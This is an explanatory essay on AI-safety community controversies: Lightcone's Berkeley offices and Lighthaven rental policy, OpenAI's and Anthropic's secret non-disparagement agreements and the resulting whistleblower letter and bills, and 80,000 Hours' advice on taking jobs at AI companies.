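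Pace connected this to the offices by listing OpenAI and Anthropic, along with FTX and the Centre for Effective Altruism, among the main projects that would benefit from what Lightcone put into the communities. He didn't think they lived up to principles such as integrity and truth-seeking. The organisations that did, in his view, such as MIRI, had closed or gone without support.

### FTX, careerism and the work of running an office

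Lightcone had other reasons for closing the offices that were unrelated to people working at AI companies. Habryka thought the fraud at FTX was an extreme result of common habits, including a loose attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by the good they would do. Pace saw more and more careerists. One person at the offices told him they often couldn't tell whether newcomers who asked about research were interested in it or trying to learn how to get rewarded. Another had come to help look for the "next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but admitted knowing little about Yudkowsky. Habryka feared that he had created an inner circle by opening the offices, and he worried about being left out of it himself.

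Pace had also hoped that people at the offices would help each other grow and start things together, but few new projects came from people who had met there. The offices were hard to experiment with, because once Lightcone had promised someone a desk, its main job was to let them work undisturbed. Lightcone had meanwhile bought the Rose Garden Inn, a nearby hotel, and running both sites would have taken up much of Pace's week.

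Money seems to have mattered less. Pace said in the comments that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for the offices. He had thought they were worth running for most of the time they were open, and he wanted to leave mainly because Lightcone could do something better. Habryka had stronger doubts and thought the offices might be making things worse. Someone else could usefully have taken over the lease if Pace was right, but not if Habryka was.

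### Whether the offices sped up AI

The commenter who had asked about OpenAI's origins also asked how the offices in particular would lead to more AI companies. The commenter's impression was that the atmosphere there strongly suggested that speeding up advanced AI was bad. The commenter also argued that a particular project could do good even if the communities as a whole did harm, and that Lightcone had published a list of possible harms without weighing any benefits against them.

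Pace didn't address the question about AI companies or the point about atmosphere, but he did answer the commenter's question about how the offices could contribute to a disaster like FTX. In one story, which he said was not the only one, someone clever and charismatic but with terrible ethics gets into the office through good standing, persuades able people there to come and do good with them, and then uses them for something corrupt. Habryka's list from October contains a possible answer to the question about AI companies. If worrying about AI tends to make people build it, an office full of worried people could produce founders even though everyone there disapproves of haste. The people who started Anthropic had left OpenAI partly over safety. A count of how many of the 500 or 600 users later took jobs at AI companies, and which jobs, would help settle the matter, but nobody in the discussion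 offered one.

The offices also had benefits. Before they closed, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each. He learned of some benefits he hadn't known about, and became more hopeful about building something similar later.

Another commenter agreed with closing the offices but thought Lightcone's influence had been positive and massive. They now believed alignment was much easier than it had seemed, and had cut their estimate of the chance of doom from 80% to between 1% and 10%. Someone replied that easy alignment wouldn't by itself show that Lightcone had helped. A third reader argued that if researchers can solve alignment by ordinary trial and error, recruiting and training more of them does enough good to outweigh whatever they add to capabilities. On this reader's account, they achieve little if alignment is very hard,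 and still make AI more powerful.

But if alignment is very easy, extra researchers are also less necessary, because the companies would probably manage without them. The case for the offices is therefore strongest if alignment is hard enough to need more people but easy enough for them to make progress.

Others argued about the cost. One commenter mistook the yearly figure for staff time for a monthly one and put the total at $185,000 a month. Another used that total to argue that the money could pay for 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be working on AI risk. If 30 full-time users of the Berkeley offices would each have been a third less productive elsewhere, the offices added only the equivalent of ten people. At the corrected cost of about $116,000 a month, the money would pay for 31 Europeans, still about three times as many. Pace replied that it's easy to find 50 people who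 will accept money and much harder to get them to do something specific and difficult. He added that the big funders had more money than they could find uses for, so the offices weren't taking it from anyone else.

### From free desks to a venue for hire

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel, with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of DeepMind and Anthropic. It had planned to move the offices there, but instead it renovated the buildings and opened them as Lighthaven, a conference venue. Early in 2025 a LessWrong reader asked Habryka why he was now prioritizing what looked like a more polished version of the offices, which he had closed because he thought they might be harmful.

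Habryka answered that Lighthaven mostly charges for things, which made people's behaviour "a lot less weird and sycophantic". It also mostly hosts programmes and events, and only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's own staff. He felt good about supporting all of them, but would feel at least very conflicted about supporting everyone who had used the offices. He also thought Lighthaven chose its guests more carefully and brought in more people from outside the communities. Lighthaven is close to what Pace had wished for in January 2023, something like a continuous festival with perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

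Charging for space deals well with the complaint about newcomers who learn to please whoever hands out the desks. It does much less to address concerns about the AI companies, which can easily pay. When Lightcone first advertised the venue, a staff member wrote on the EA Forum that they were mostly happy to trade with anyone regardless of worldview, and that agreement mattered mainly in deciding which events Lightcone would subsidise. Under this policy, Lightcone may offer a discount or free use to groups it admires, but groups it dislikes can still book at full price.

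### Sam Altman's visit

Some donors hadn't understood the policy that way. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin complained in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025) that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin had donated to Lightcone and was staying at Lighthaven for a month-long writing programme when he published the post. He wrote that Habryka, when asked about the event, had said Lightcone would be fine with AI companies using the venue to recruit for capabilities work, perhaps at a higher price "as a tax".

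Samin objected that donors weren't getting what they thought they were paying for. According to Lighthaven's website, the venue existed to host events that would "improve humanity's long-term trajectory". Friends of his had given money to keep such a place open, and regretted it when they heard about the policy. He said he wouldn't donate to a very nice Marriott that had once hosted an effective altruism conference and would host capabilities events just as readily.

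The post's score on LessWrong fell to −60 within about a day. But much of the post was about a private quarrel over whether Habryka should have promised to keep some information confidential, so the score is poor evidence of what readers thought about renting to AI companies.

In the comments on the post, which Samin retitled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka defended having Altman at Lighthaven, saying it was good to invite people like him to events such as the Progress Conference, which the venue had hosted. He hoped Lighthaven would lead to conversations between many people he thinks are harming the world.

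One commenter thought inviting Altman was almost always a mistake. The commenter accused him of lying to people and of stealing OpenAI from the non-profit that had controlled it, and wanted anyone who did such things to be shunned. The commenter argued that most people at a friendly conference would assume a speaker was acting in good faith, but that it might sometimes be worthwhile to invite Altman to a negotiation where everyone was already suspicious. Another participant in the writing programme was glad that Altman had come and saw no use in cutting every tie to OpenAI. This participant thought the safety communities might influence him a little, but didn't expect much.

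The distinction between a conference and a negotiation is a good one, because Altman might have to concede something in a negotiation, while a conference speaker gets an audience whether or not he concedes anything. The best defence of the invitation is that the audience could question him, though the strength of that defence depends a lot on whether they did.

Charging AI companies higher rent would not have kept Altman away, because he came as a speaker at someone else's conference. To exclude him, Lightcone would have had to tell a customer whom it could invite. The commenter had assumed that the organisers were naive and that Lightcone had merely failed to object, and thought worse of Lightcone after learning that Habryka approved.

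Lighthaven does ban some people. Samin later added to his post that he was on a ban list that Lightcone shares with event organisers. He could understand being banned from Lightcone's own events but found it strange to be banned from other people's events at Lighthaven, especially when a well-known Twitter advocate of speeding up AI still attended events there. If he is right about the advocate, working to accelerate AI is not enough to get a person banned from Lighthaven.

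### Charging a company more instead of excluding it

On recruiting events, Habryka said Samin's report was "technically true" but that everything depended on the size of the tax. It might be three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, and could cover a large part of Lightcone's running costs for many months. He thought there should be "some price for basically anything", though he didn't mean this quite literally. He asked donors who strongly disagreed to let him know, but didn't withdraw the policy. One commenter recalled that Habryka's earlier remark about renting to the companies hadn't suggested a heavy tax, and was happy that the dispute had made him clarify it.

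Lightcone's first advertised conference rates were as high as $250 per person per day. At the top rate, a two-day event for 300 people would cost $150,000. Four times that is $600,000, about two months of Lighthaven's expenses in 2025.

Habryka argued that at a high enough price an AI company would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so even someone opposed on principle to helping these companies should accept the deal. A commenter pointed out that a company willing to pay presumably thinks it is gaining. A sensible company would refuse a price that was sure to exceed the benefit, so such a price works as a ban. The same commenter thought that charging that much might be a reasonable rule. Habryka said his policy didn't rule this out, but he guessed there were prices both sides would accept.

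If so, a defence of the policy has to rest on what Lightcone does with the money. When a company pays more than its event costs to host, Lightcone can spend the difference on LessWrong or on free space for safety researchers. The deal is worth making if that spending reduces risk by more than the event increases it. The increase may be small, because a company that Lighthaven turns away can hold the same event in a hotel.

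But a company that could use a hotel has little reason to pay four times the usual price. It may like the gardens and not care about the money. Otherwise it is probably paying for something a hotel can't offer, such as an audience that trusts the venue, and the company's presence then does more harm than the comparison with a hotel suggests. So the more a company is willing to pay, the more carefully Lightcone should ask what the company is buying.

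Habryka likes charging because free desks made guests flatter their host, but large payments from one company could make Lightcone dependent on it and inclined to flatter it. In late 2025 he warned that Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million in donations. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. With so little to spare, Lightcone would find it hard to refuse a second booking from a customer who had paid $600,000 for the first. It also runs LessWrong, where people criticise AI companies, and Habryka has already had requests to remove such criticism.

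How much say donors should have depends partly on how much of Lighthaven they pay for. Habryka said the venue mostly funds itself and accounts for about 10% of Lightcone Infrastructure's budget in net spending, most of it on events that couldn't otherwise take place. Lightcone estimated that about $500,000 in donations went into Lighthaven over a year. In 2025, donors also covered $1 million in interest on the property that Lightcone had deferred from 2024. Donors who helped Lightcone keep the buildings have a fair claim to know who may rent them, even if an AI company would pay well above cost.

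Habryka was confident that almost all donors would accept some exchange in which Lightcone gave a company a tiny benefit and used the company's money for something good. Samin said he knew of two donors who were unhappy, and Habryka invited him to run a survey. Until someone does, Lightcone could avoid most of the disappointment among donors by stating the policy, with a rough price, wherever it asks for donations to Lighthaven.

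## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Habryka was free to refuse when influential people asked him to take down LessWrong posts that criticised OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff had less freedom, because the company expected them to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) when they left, and to keep the agreement secret. Few people outside OpenAI knew about this until May 2024.

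### What a departing employee signed

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's future value. Employees earn equity over time, as it "vests", and normally keep vested equity after leaving. To keep theirs, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a "general release", a document that gives up legal claims against the company, and OpenAI's version included a promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed the practice, wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

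OpenAI could also control when people sold their equity. Its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff mostly had to wait for tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares. Piper reported that when some departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned that it might leave them out of future sales. In some cases it gave people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60.

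*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the spring of 2024, reproduces the main clauses of the agreement. The signer had to keep the terms "completely confidential" forever and was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered from a breach. Even saying "I can't discuss OpenAI because of a contract" would have broken the contract. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether someone was silent because they had signed or because they had no complaints.

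People disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. According to the post, a clause about "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships banned anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include proposing a regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, thought the clause only stopped people from taking those relationships for themselves. Hilton's narrower reading seems more natural, but the ban on disparaging statements could still cover a critical safety report.

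Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, had signed too. She now leads research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the comments on the post, she recalled assuming that the agreement couldn't possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told her that the whole document was unlikely to be enforceable. That would have been less reassuring to someone with most of their savings in OpenAI shares than to someone who could afford to test it in court.

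The agreements went back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was only a non-profit and had no equity it could threaten to take away. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

### The events of May 2024

Several safety researchers had already left by then. William Saunders resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the release, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of what his family owned. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't sure what he would say and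 was a bit scared of media attention. He still had to keep OpenAI's secrets under an agreement he had signed when he joined.

In mid-May, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. They led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up less than a year earlier to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi listed seven safety researchers known to have left within six months, including Sutskever and Leike.

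Piper's first report appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement.

On 22 May Piper published internal documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed papers that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over it. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every page. But OpenAI's chief operating officer also signed exit papers containing the old wording on 29 April 2024, about two months after the company, by its own account, had noticed the problem.

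On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from their existing promises. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore said the release covered a majority of former employees.

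The letters left some doubts. Barnes pointed out that her original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, and she had received an email. OpenAI had promised not to cancel shares, but it didn't say whether a critic would be able to sell them.

Before OpenAI backed down, LessWrong readers discussed whether donors should reward Kokotajlo. One asked whether he would have done more good by signing the agreement and giving the money away. Another thought he could reveal little about safety that the world really needed to know. Both comments leave out what his refusal did for other people. He could tell a reporter about the agreement because he hadn't signed it, and within days of the first report OpenAI was releasing former colleagues from theirs, though he could not have counted on that result. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its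 AI 2027 report, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton were among the seven who signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

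The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and don't have to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few who can hold them to account. Existing whistleblower laws help little because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

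They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risks, or use vested pay to punish such criticism.
2. It would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
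4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle, but the fourth is much more demanding. The signatories accepted that employees should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to keep the freedom to go public until then. They didn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and an employee who decides wrongly could publish something that helps a rival or a thief. Still, without some version of this principle, employees who are free to call a company reckless may be unable to give the evidence.

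In September 2024, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI and similar companies would make responsible decisions about general AI on their own. He attached the letter to his testimony.

### Anthropic's agreements

A few weeks after the letter, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that signers had to keep secret. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had spent six months at Anthropic, confirmed that he had signed one when he left in mid-2022. He received cash for it and had no equity to lose. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered turning down the money.

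Nanda had also signed "A Right to Warn", publicly asking companies not to use such agreements while he was under one himself. Readers of the letter could not have known this.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied these agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

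Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen were clear and prohibited any mention of the clause, and Nanda said the same about his own. McCandlish then explained that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a secret agreement. Another reader asked why the company had waited for Habryka to raise the matter instead of speaking up as soon as the news about OpenAI broke. At Nanda's request, Anthropic released him from his whole agreement, not only on safety matters.

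One commenter defended Anthropic by pointing out that both clauses are ordinary in severance agreements. The templates the commenter's start-up had received from an investor and a law firm included both. Someone who refuses a severance offer loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas OpenAI threatened to take what people had already earned, which put much more pressure on them to sign. In both cases, though, the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing which former employees had promised not to criticise the company.

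### What outsiders could learn from silence

Hundreds of people had left OpenAI by 2024, and many had friends in the AI safety communities. One might have expected some of them to mention anything badly wrong there, so their silence seemed to be weak evidence that things were all right.

The agreements made former employees' silence weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that something is seriously wrong at a company. Each former employee has a 10% chance of complaining publicly if something is wrong, and a 2% chance if nothing is. If 20 former employees say nothing, the outsider should lower the 50% to about 15%. But if a secret agreement makes everyone ten times less likely to speak, the outsider should lower it only to about 46%. An outsider who didn't know about the agreement would still lower it to 15%, and so would be far too reassured.

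The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the 20 people decided independently whether to speak. Former colleagues often stay quiet for the same reasons, such as waiting for someone more senior to speak first, in which case the silence of all 20 may be little more evidence than the silence of one.

Barnes's account suggests that silence would have been poor evidence even without the agreements. She said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, though signing had probably made some difference, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. But she thought other pressures did more to prevent criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person learned inside a company. A company can also become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's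 friends who still work there. And many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Hilton added that most people aren't inclined to attack a former employer or get involved in a controversy. Piper said that the overwhelming majority of those who received OpenAI's release from the agreement made no immediate public comment. One would expect this if the agreement had been only one of several reasons for their silence.

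*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out which former employees were still bound by the agreements. It estimated that over 500 people might have signed one, and invited those who were free to say so. The idea came from companies that post a notice saying they have received no secret demand for customer data, and remove it if they receive one. If enough former employees said they were free, the silence of the others would suggest that they were still bound. The post reported that only five people had publicly confirmed their release, and inferred that OpenAI probably hadn't released everyone.

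Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had released them from their agreements, and many others had confirmed this too. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she had heard of nobody who signed after 2019 and was still bound. Those who had left earlier didn't reliably get an email, but could be released if they asked. One of them had stayed quiet about his release because he thought he still couldn't admit that the agreement had existed, and had to ask OpenAI for permission.

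Before May 2024, people took former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints. Afterwards, some tried to correct for this by taking silence as a sign that OpenAI was still gagging them, which seems to have been mostly wrong. In both cases, people underestimated how often former employees say nothing for reasons that have little to do with complaints or gag agreements.

The post's argument was stronger when it concerned people in positions of trust. Its list of former staff who might have signed included Paul Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British equivalent. Hilton replied that most such jobs don't involve criticising companies, and that officials have good reasons to avoid it anyway. Another commenter thought it unfair to call anyone's conduct a serious breach of trust without clear evidence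 that the agreement had influenced it. A third asked how anyone could get this evidence, since outsiders can't tell whether someone is quiet because of a contract or because they have nothing to say.

This last point is a good reason to require disclosure when a person takes such a job. A government that hires an evaluator needs to know about the contract in advance, whether or not it can prove that the contract would have changed the evaluator's judgement. An agreement that the evaluator may not mention prevents this disclosure, which is a stronger objection to it than the loss of a few critical blog posts. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, confirmed that he had not signed one.

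Some people in the communities began disclosing their own agreements on their LessWrong profiles. One commenter said that signing even a confidentiality agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading an AI safety organisation. Another, who had signed at least three of OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for a short job and two visits, strongly disagreed, arguing that such agreements are normal and let people share what they learned elsewhere. But this commenter thought a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence as approval. Others wanted consequences for OpenAI itself, including that career advisers stop listing its jobs.

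Employees' silence can still be informative if speaking up is easy and expected. Barnes liked Christiano's idea for achieving this. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a given level of danger, and employees could anonymously attach objections for everyone to see. If employees can object to a promise at little risk and none do, outsiders learn more than they would from the silence of people who would risk friendships and a lawsuit by speaking. The system would work only if staff trusted the anonymity and knew enough to judge the promise.

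### Contracts and law since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would drop non-disparagement clauses from their standard paperwork. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide updated in August 2024, still warned that a company might find other ways to pressure people who leave. Since then, employees have criticised their companies more openly, including in resignations and letters in 2026. Because a company might not keep its promise to change its contracts, campaigners have also asked for a law.

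In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* said that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements were discouraging staff from going to the government. The bill deals with one of the main complaints in "A Right to Warn". According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It also covers former employees and independent contractors.

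According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffers retaliation could get the job back and double the back pay owed. The worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss. That list is narrower than the signatories wanted, since they also asked for the right to warn the public.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bill meets most of the standards for a strong law but has gaps. It might not protect outside evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models, even though they may see a dangerous result before anyone else outside the company does. It also might not protect employees who report violations of state AI law, which matters because states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic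 risks.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. A House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), also included protection against retaliation. Its sponsors later split that draft into 11 bills. The one with safety rules for frontier AI companies was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

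Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier AI, but with a Republican in the White House, what will become law, and when, is uncertain.

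## Career advice and job listings: 80,000 Hours and OpenAI

After OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, some people wanted career advisers, mainly 80,000 Hours, to stop listing the company's jobs. 80,000 Hours is an effective altruist non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It publishes reviews of career paths, runs a podcast, talks to readers one to one and keeps an online job board. In the board's slogan, it advertises the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. People who want to work on AI safety but know nobody in the field can use the board to see who is hiring.

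The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2017, Open Philanthropy hoped its grant to OpenAI would create better careers in safety research. 80,000 Hours discloses Holden Karnofsky's ties to Coefficient Giving and Anthropic in its review of jobs at AI companies.

### What eleven experts advised

Before publishing its first review of these jobs, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* includes their full answers but no tally. By a rough count, four opposed such roles or were sceptical by default, four thought them worthwhile for many people, and three said it depended on the work or the person. 80,000 Hours had picked people it knew disagreed with each other, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each opinion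 is.

One expert who favoured such jobs noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. The expert thought someone who learned from the work, and perhaps went on to lead a new area of safety research, would do enough good to far outweigh that. Another expert thought one person could matter a great deal, because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress.

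The 1/6,000 figure is easier to judge as time. If progress is proportional to the number of people working on AI, a year's work by one extra person brings dangerous systems forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. But every safety researcher loses that time. If there are 1,000 of them, together they lose two months of one person's work. Far fewer than 6,000 people build the most capable models, and if the true number is also 1,000, the world loses a full year of safety work for each year of capabilities work. The job is then worth taking only if each year in it adds more than a year's worth of safety work later. A good researcher might manage that, but it is much harder than one would guess from the 1/6,000 figure.

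How much the lost time matters depends on how much safety research can be done before more capable models exist. One opponent imagined an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives only five years after building it. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, so they would need 10 years beforehand for the other half. If artificial general intelligence arrived in eight years, they would run out of time. Other experts thought that some safety research can't begin until models are more capable. To the extent that they are right, losing a year now matters less.

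Two of the opponents also cared a lot about secrecy. They thought capabilities work did the most damage when a company published it, released the model, or made AI look so profitable that others started their own companies.

Even some experts who were open to capabilities jobs worried about how such a job might change the person who took it. One expert would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk from AI was overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that view. This expert supported junior people taking such jobs only if they kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risk.

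### The reviews of June 2023 and August 2024

In the first review, published in June 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but it didn't feel able to say which of them people should work for. It thought the biggest effect of such a job for someone early in their career was probably career capital (skills, contacts and credentials), because junior staff have little impact of any kind. It called broadly advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful", but guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that might do this, and said it could easily change its mind. When a reader asked for more help choosing a company, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

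In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these jobs. The new version, published in August, still concluded overall that "it's complicated", but it made the case against taking them much more forcefully and described the turmoil at OpenAI.

The revised review divides jobs by what they do. 80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research, some governance work, writing a company's safety rules, and information security. Each of these jobs deals with a particular danger, so a person can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. 80,000 Hours guesses, for example, that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company. Employees can also study stronger models and use more computing power than outsiders can. Most other jobs, including sales, marketing, fundraising,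 and building larger models, mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress. 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid these jobs unless they feel "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

80,000 Hours still rates the career capital from jobs at AI companies as among the best available, but now lists drawbacks. Colleagues may change a person's views through social pressure. A later employer that values independence, such as a government or an outside evaluator, may distrust someone who holds shares in an AI company. High pay makes it hard to leave. One commenter suggested giving away at least the difference between the company's salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay, so that people can't take the job for the money while telling themselves they took it for safety. There are also more alternatives than in the past, at government institutes, non-profits and universities.

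The main argument against working at these companies is that it could speed up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The companies aim to build it, but nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and the sooner it arrives, the less time everyone has to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful", but also gives two ways in which speed might help. If researchers slow down now while the world keeps making more chips, later progress could be more sudden. An unusually responsible company that moves fast could also keep careless ones out.

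The second of these is easy to abuse because almost everyone who likes their employer can believe it is the responsible company. 80,000 Hours itself warns that staff are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if "a primary effect" is to speed progress towards transformative AI. It doesn't treat the rule as always decisive, and it can't, because a job may have more than one primary effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, arguably sped up the whole field, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall.

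In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought work done after pre-training was less likely to hasten transformative AI than building larger models. This judgement has held up poorly too, because companies have since got much of their progress from reinforcement learning after pre-training. 80,000 Hours still had the August 2024 text up in September 2026, although it had warned that the article might go out of date quickly.

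The blogger Zvi had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's guidelines were "very wrong", and a reader quoted him under the revised review. He didn't object to people taking legitimate safety jobs. But he thought only hundreds of people, perhaps the low thousands, were directly pushing AI forward in dangerous ways, and that nobody who shared his worries should join them to build career capital. This is a strong objection to using capabilities jobs as training, because people who need experience with AI can get it with less harm at companies that aren't advancing the most capable models.

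Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, objected to asking whether a project advances capabilities at all. He thought most good safety research would fail that test, since a more honest model is also more useful. He preferred to ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. That question makes sense for choosing between research projects, but an outsider reading a job advertisement can hardly estimate the ratio.

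Another commenter feared that readers would assume the warnings applied to other people, and suggested telling readers to "err on the side of not joining". 80,000 Hours had said that careful employees can become part of a company's "conscience", but that this shouldn't be a big reason to join. Two commenters had tried something similar in ordinary workplaces. One, at 23, reported a bullying manager and won, but called it the hardest thing they had ever done. The other represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and then had several intimidating meetings with the personnel department. An employee who opposes launching a model that the whole company is counting on should probably expect worse treatment.

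### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

People often answer the argument about acceleration with replaceability, since hundreds of qualified people may apply for the same capabilities job.

In an example with invented numbers, a company offers a job to someone who would do 100 units of capabilities work a year. If that person declines, there is a 70% chance that the company hires a runner-up who would do 90 units, and a 30% chance that the job stays empty. Declining would therefore reduce the company's capabilities work by an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 units a year. A candidate who ignores replacement would estimate the effect of taking the job at 100 units, and one who thinks a runner-up is certain would estimate it at 10.

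80,000 Hours thinks the argument from replaceability "isn't that strong". An offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, say at a level of 100 rather than 90. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, which makes it more likely that a declined job would stay unfilled. More generally, a larger supply of talent means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. It also argues on moral grounds that people should avoid doing something harmful themselves even if it would happen anyway.

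The first two reasons are good, and in the illustration they account for all 37 units. The difficulty of modelling is a weaker reason, since someone who can't estimate the effect of replacement has no better grounds for assuming 100 than 10. The moral reason doesn't depend on the numbers, and it will persuade only people who think it matters who does the harm.

A commenter called JackM thought the review had missed that a person who worries about AI might do the same job more safely than the runner-up, by helping the safety teams or raising concerns with managers. Suppose this caution is worth 20 units. Taking the job then does good if a runner-up is certain, because the extra harm is only 10 units, but it still does harm if the loss is 37 units. JackM's suggestion that effective altruists might apply even for jobs that speed up AI therefore holds only if replacement is close to certain or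 one careful employee makes a large difference.

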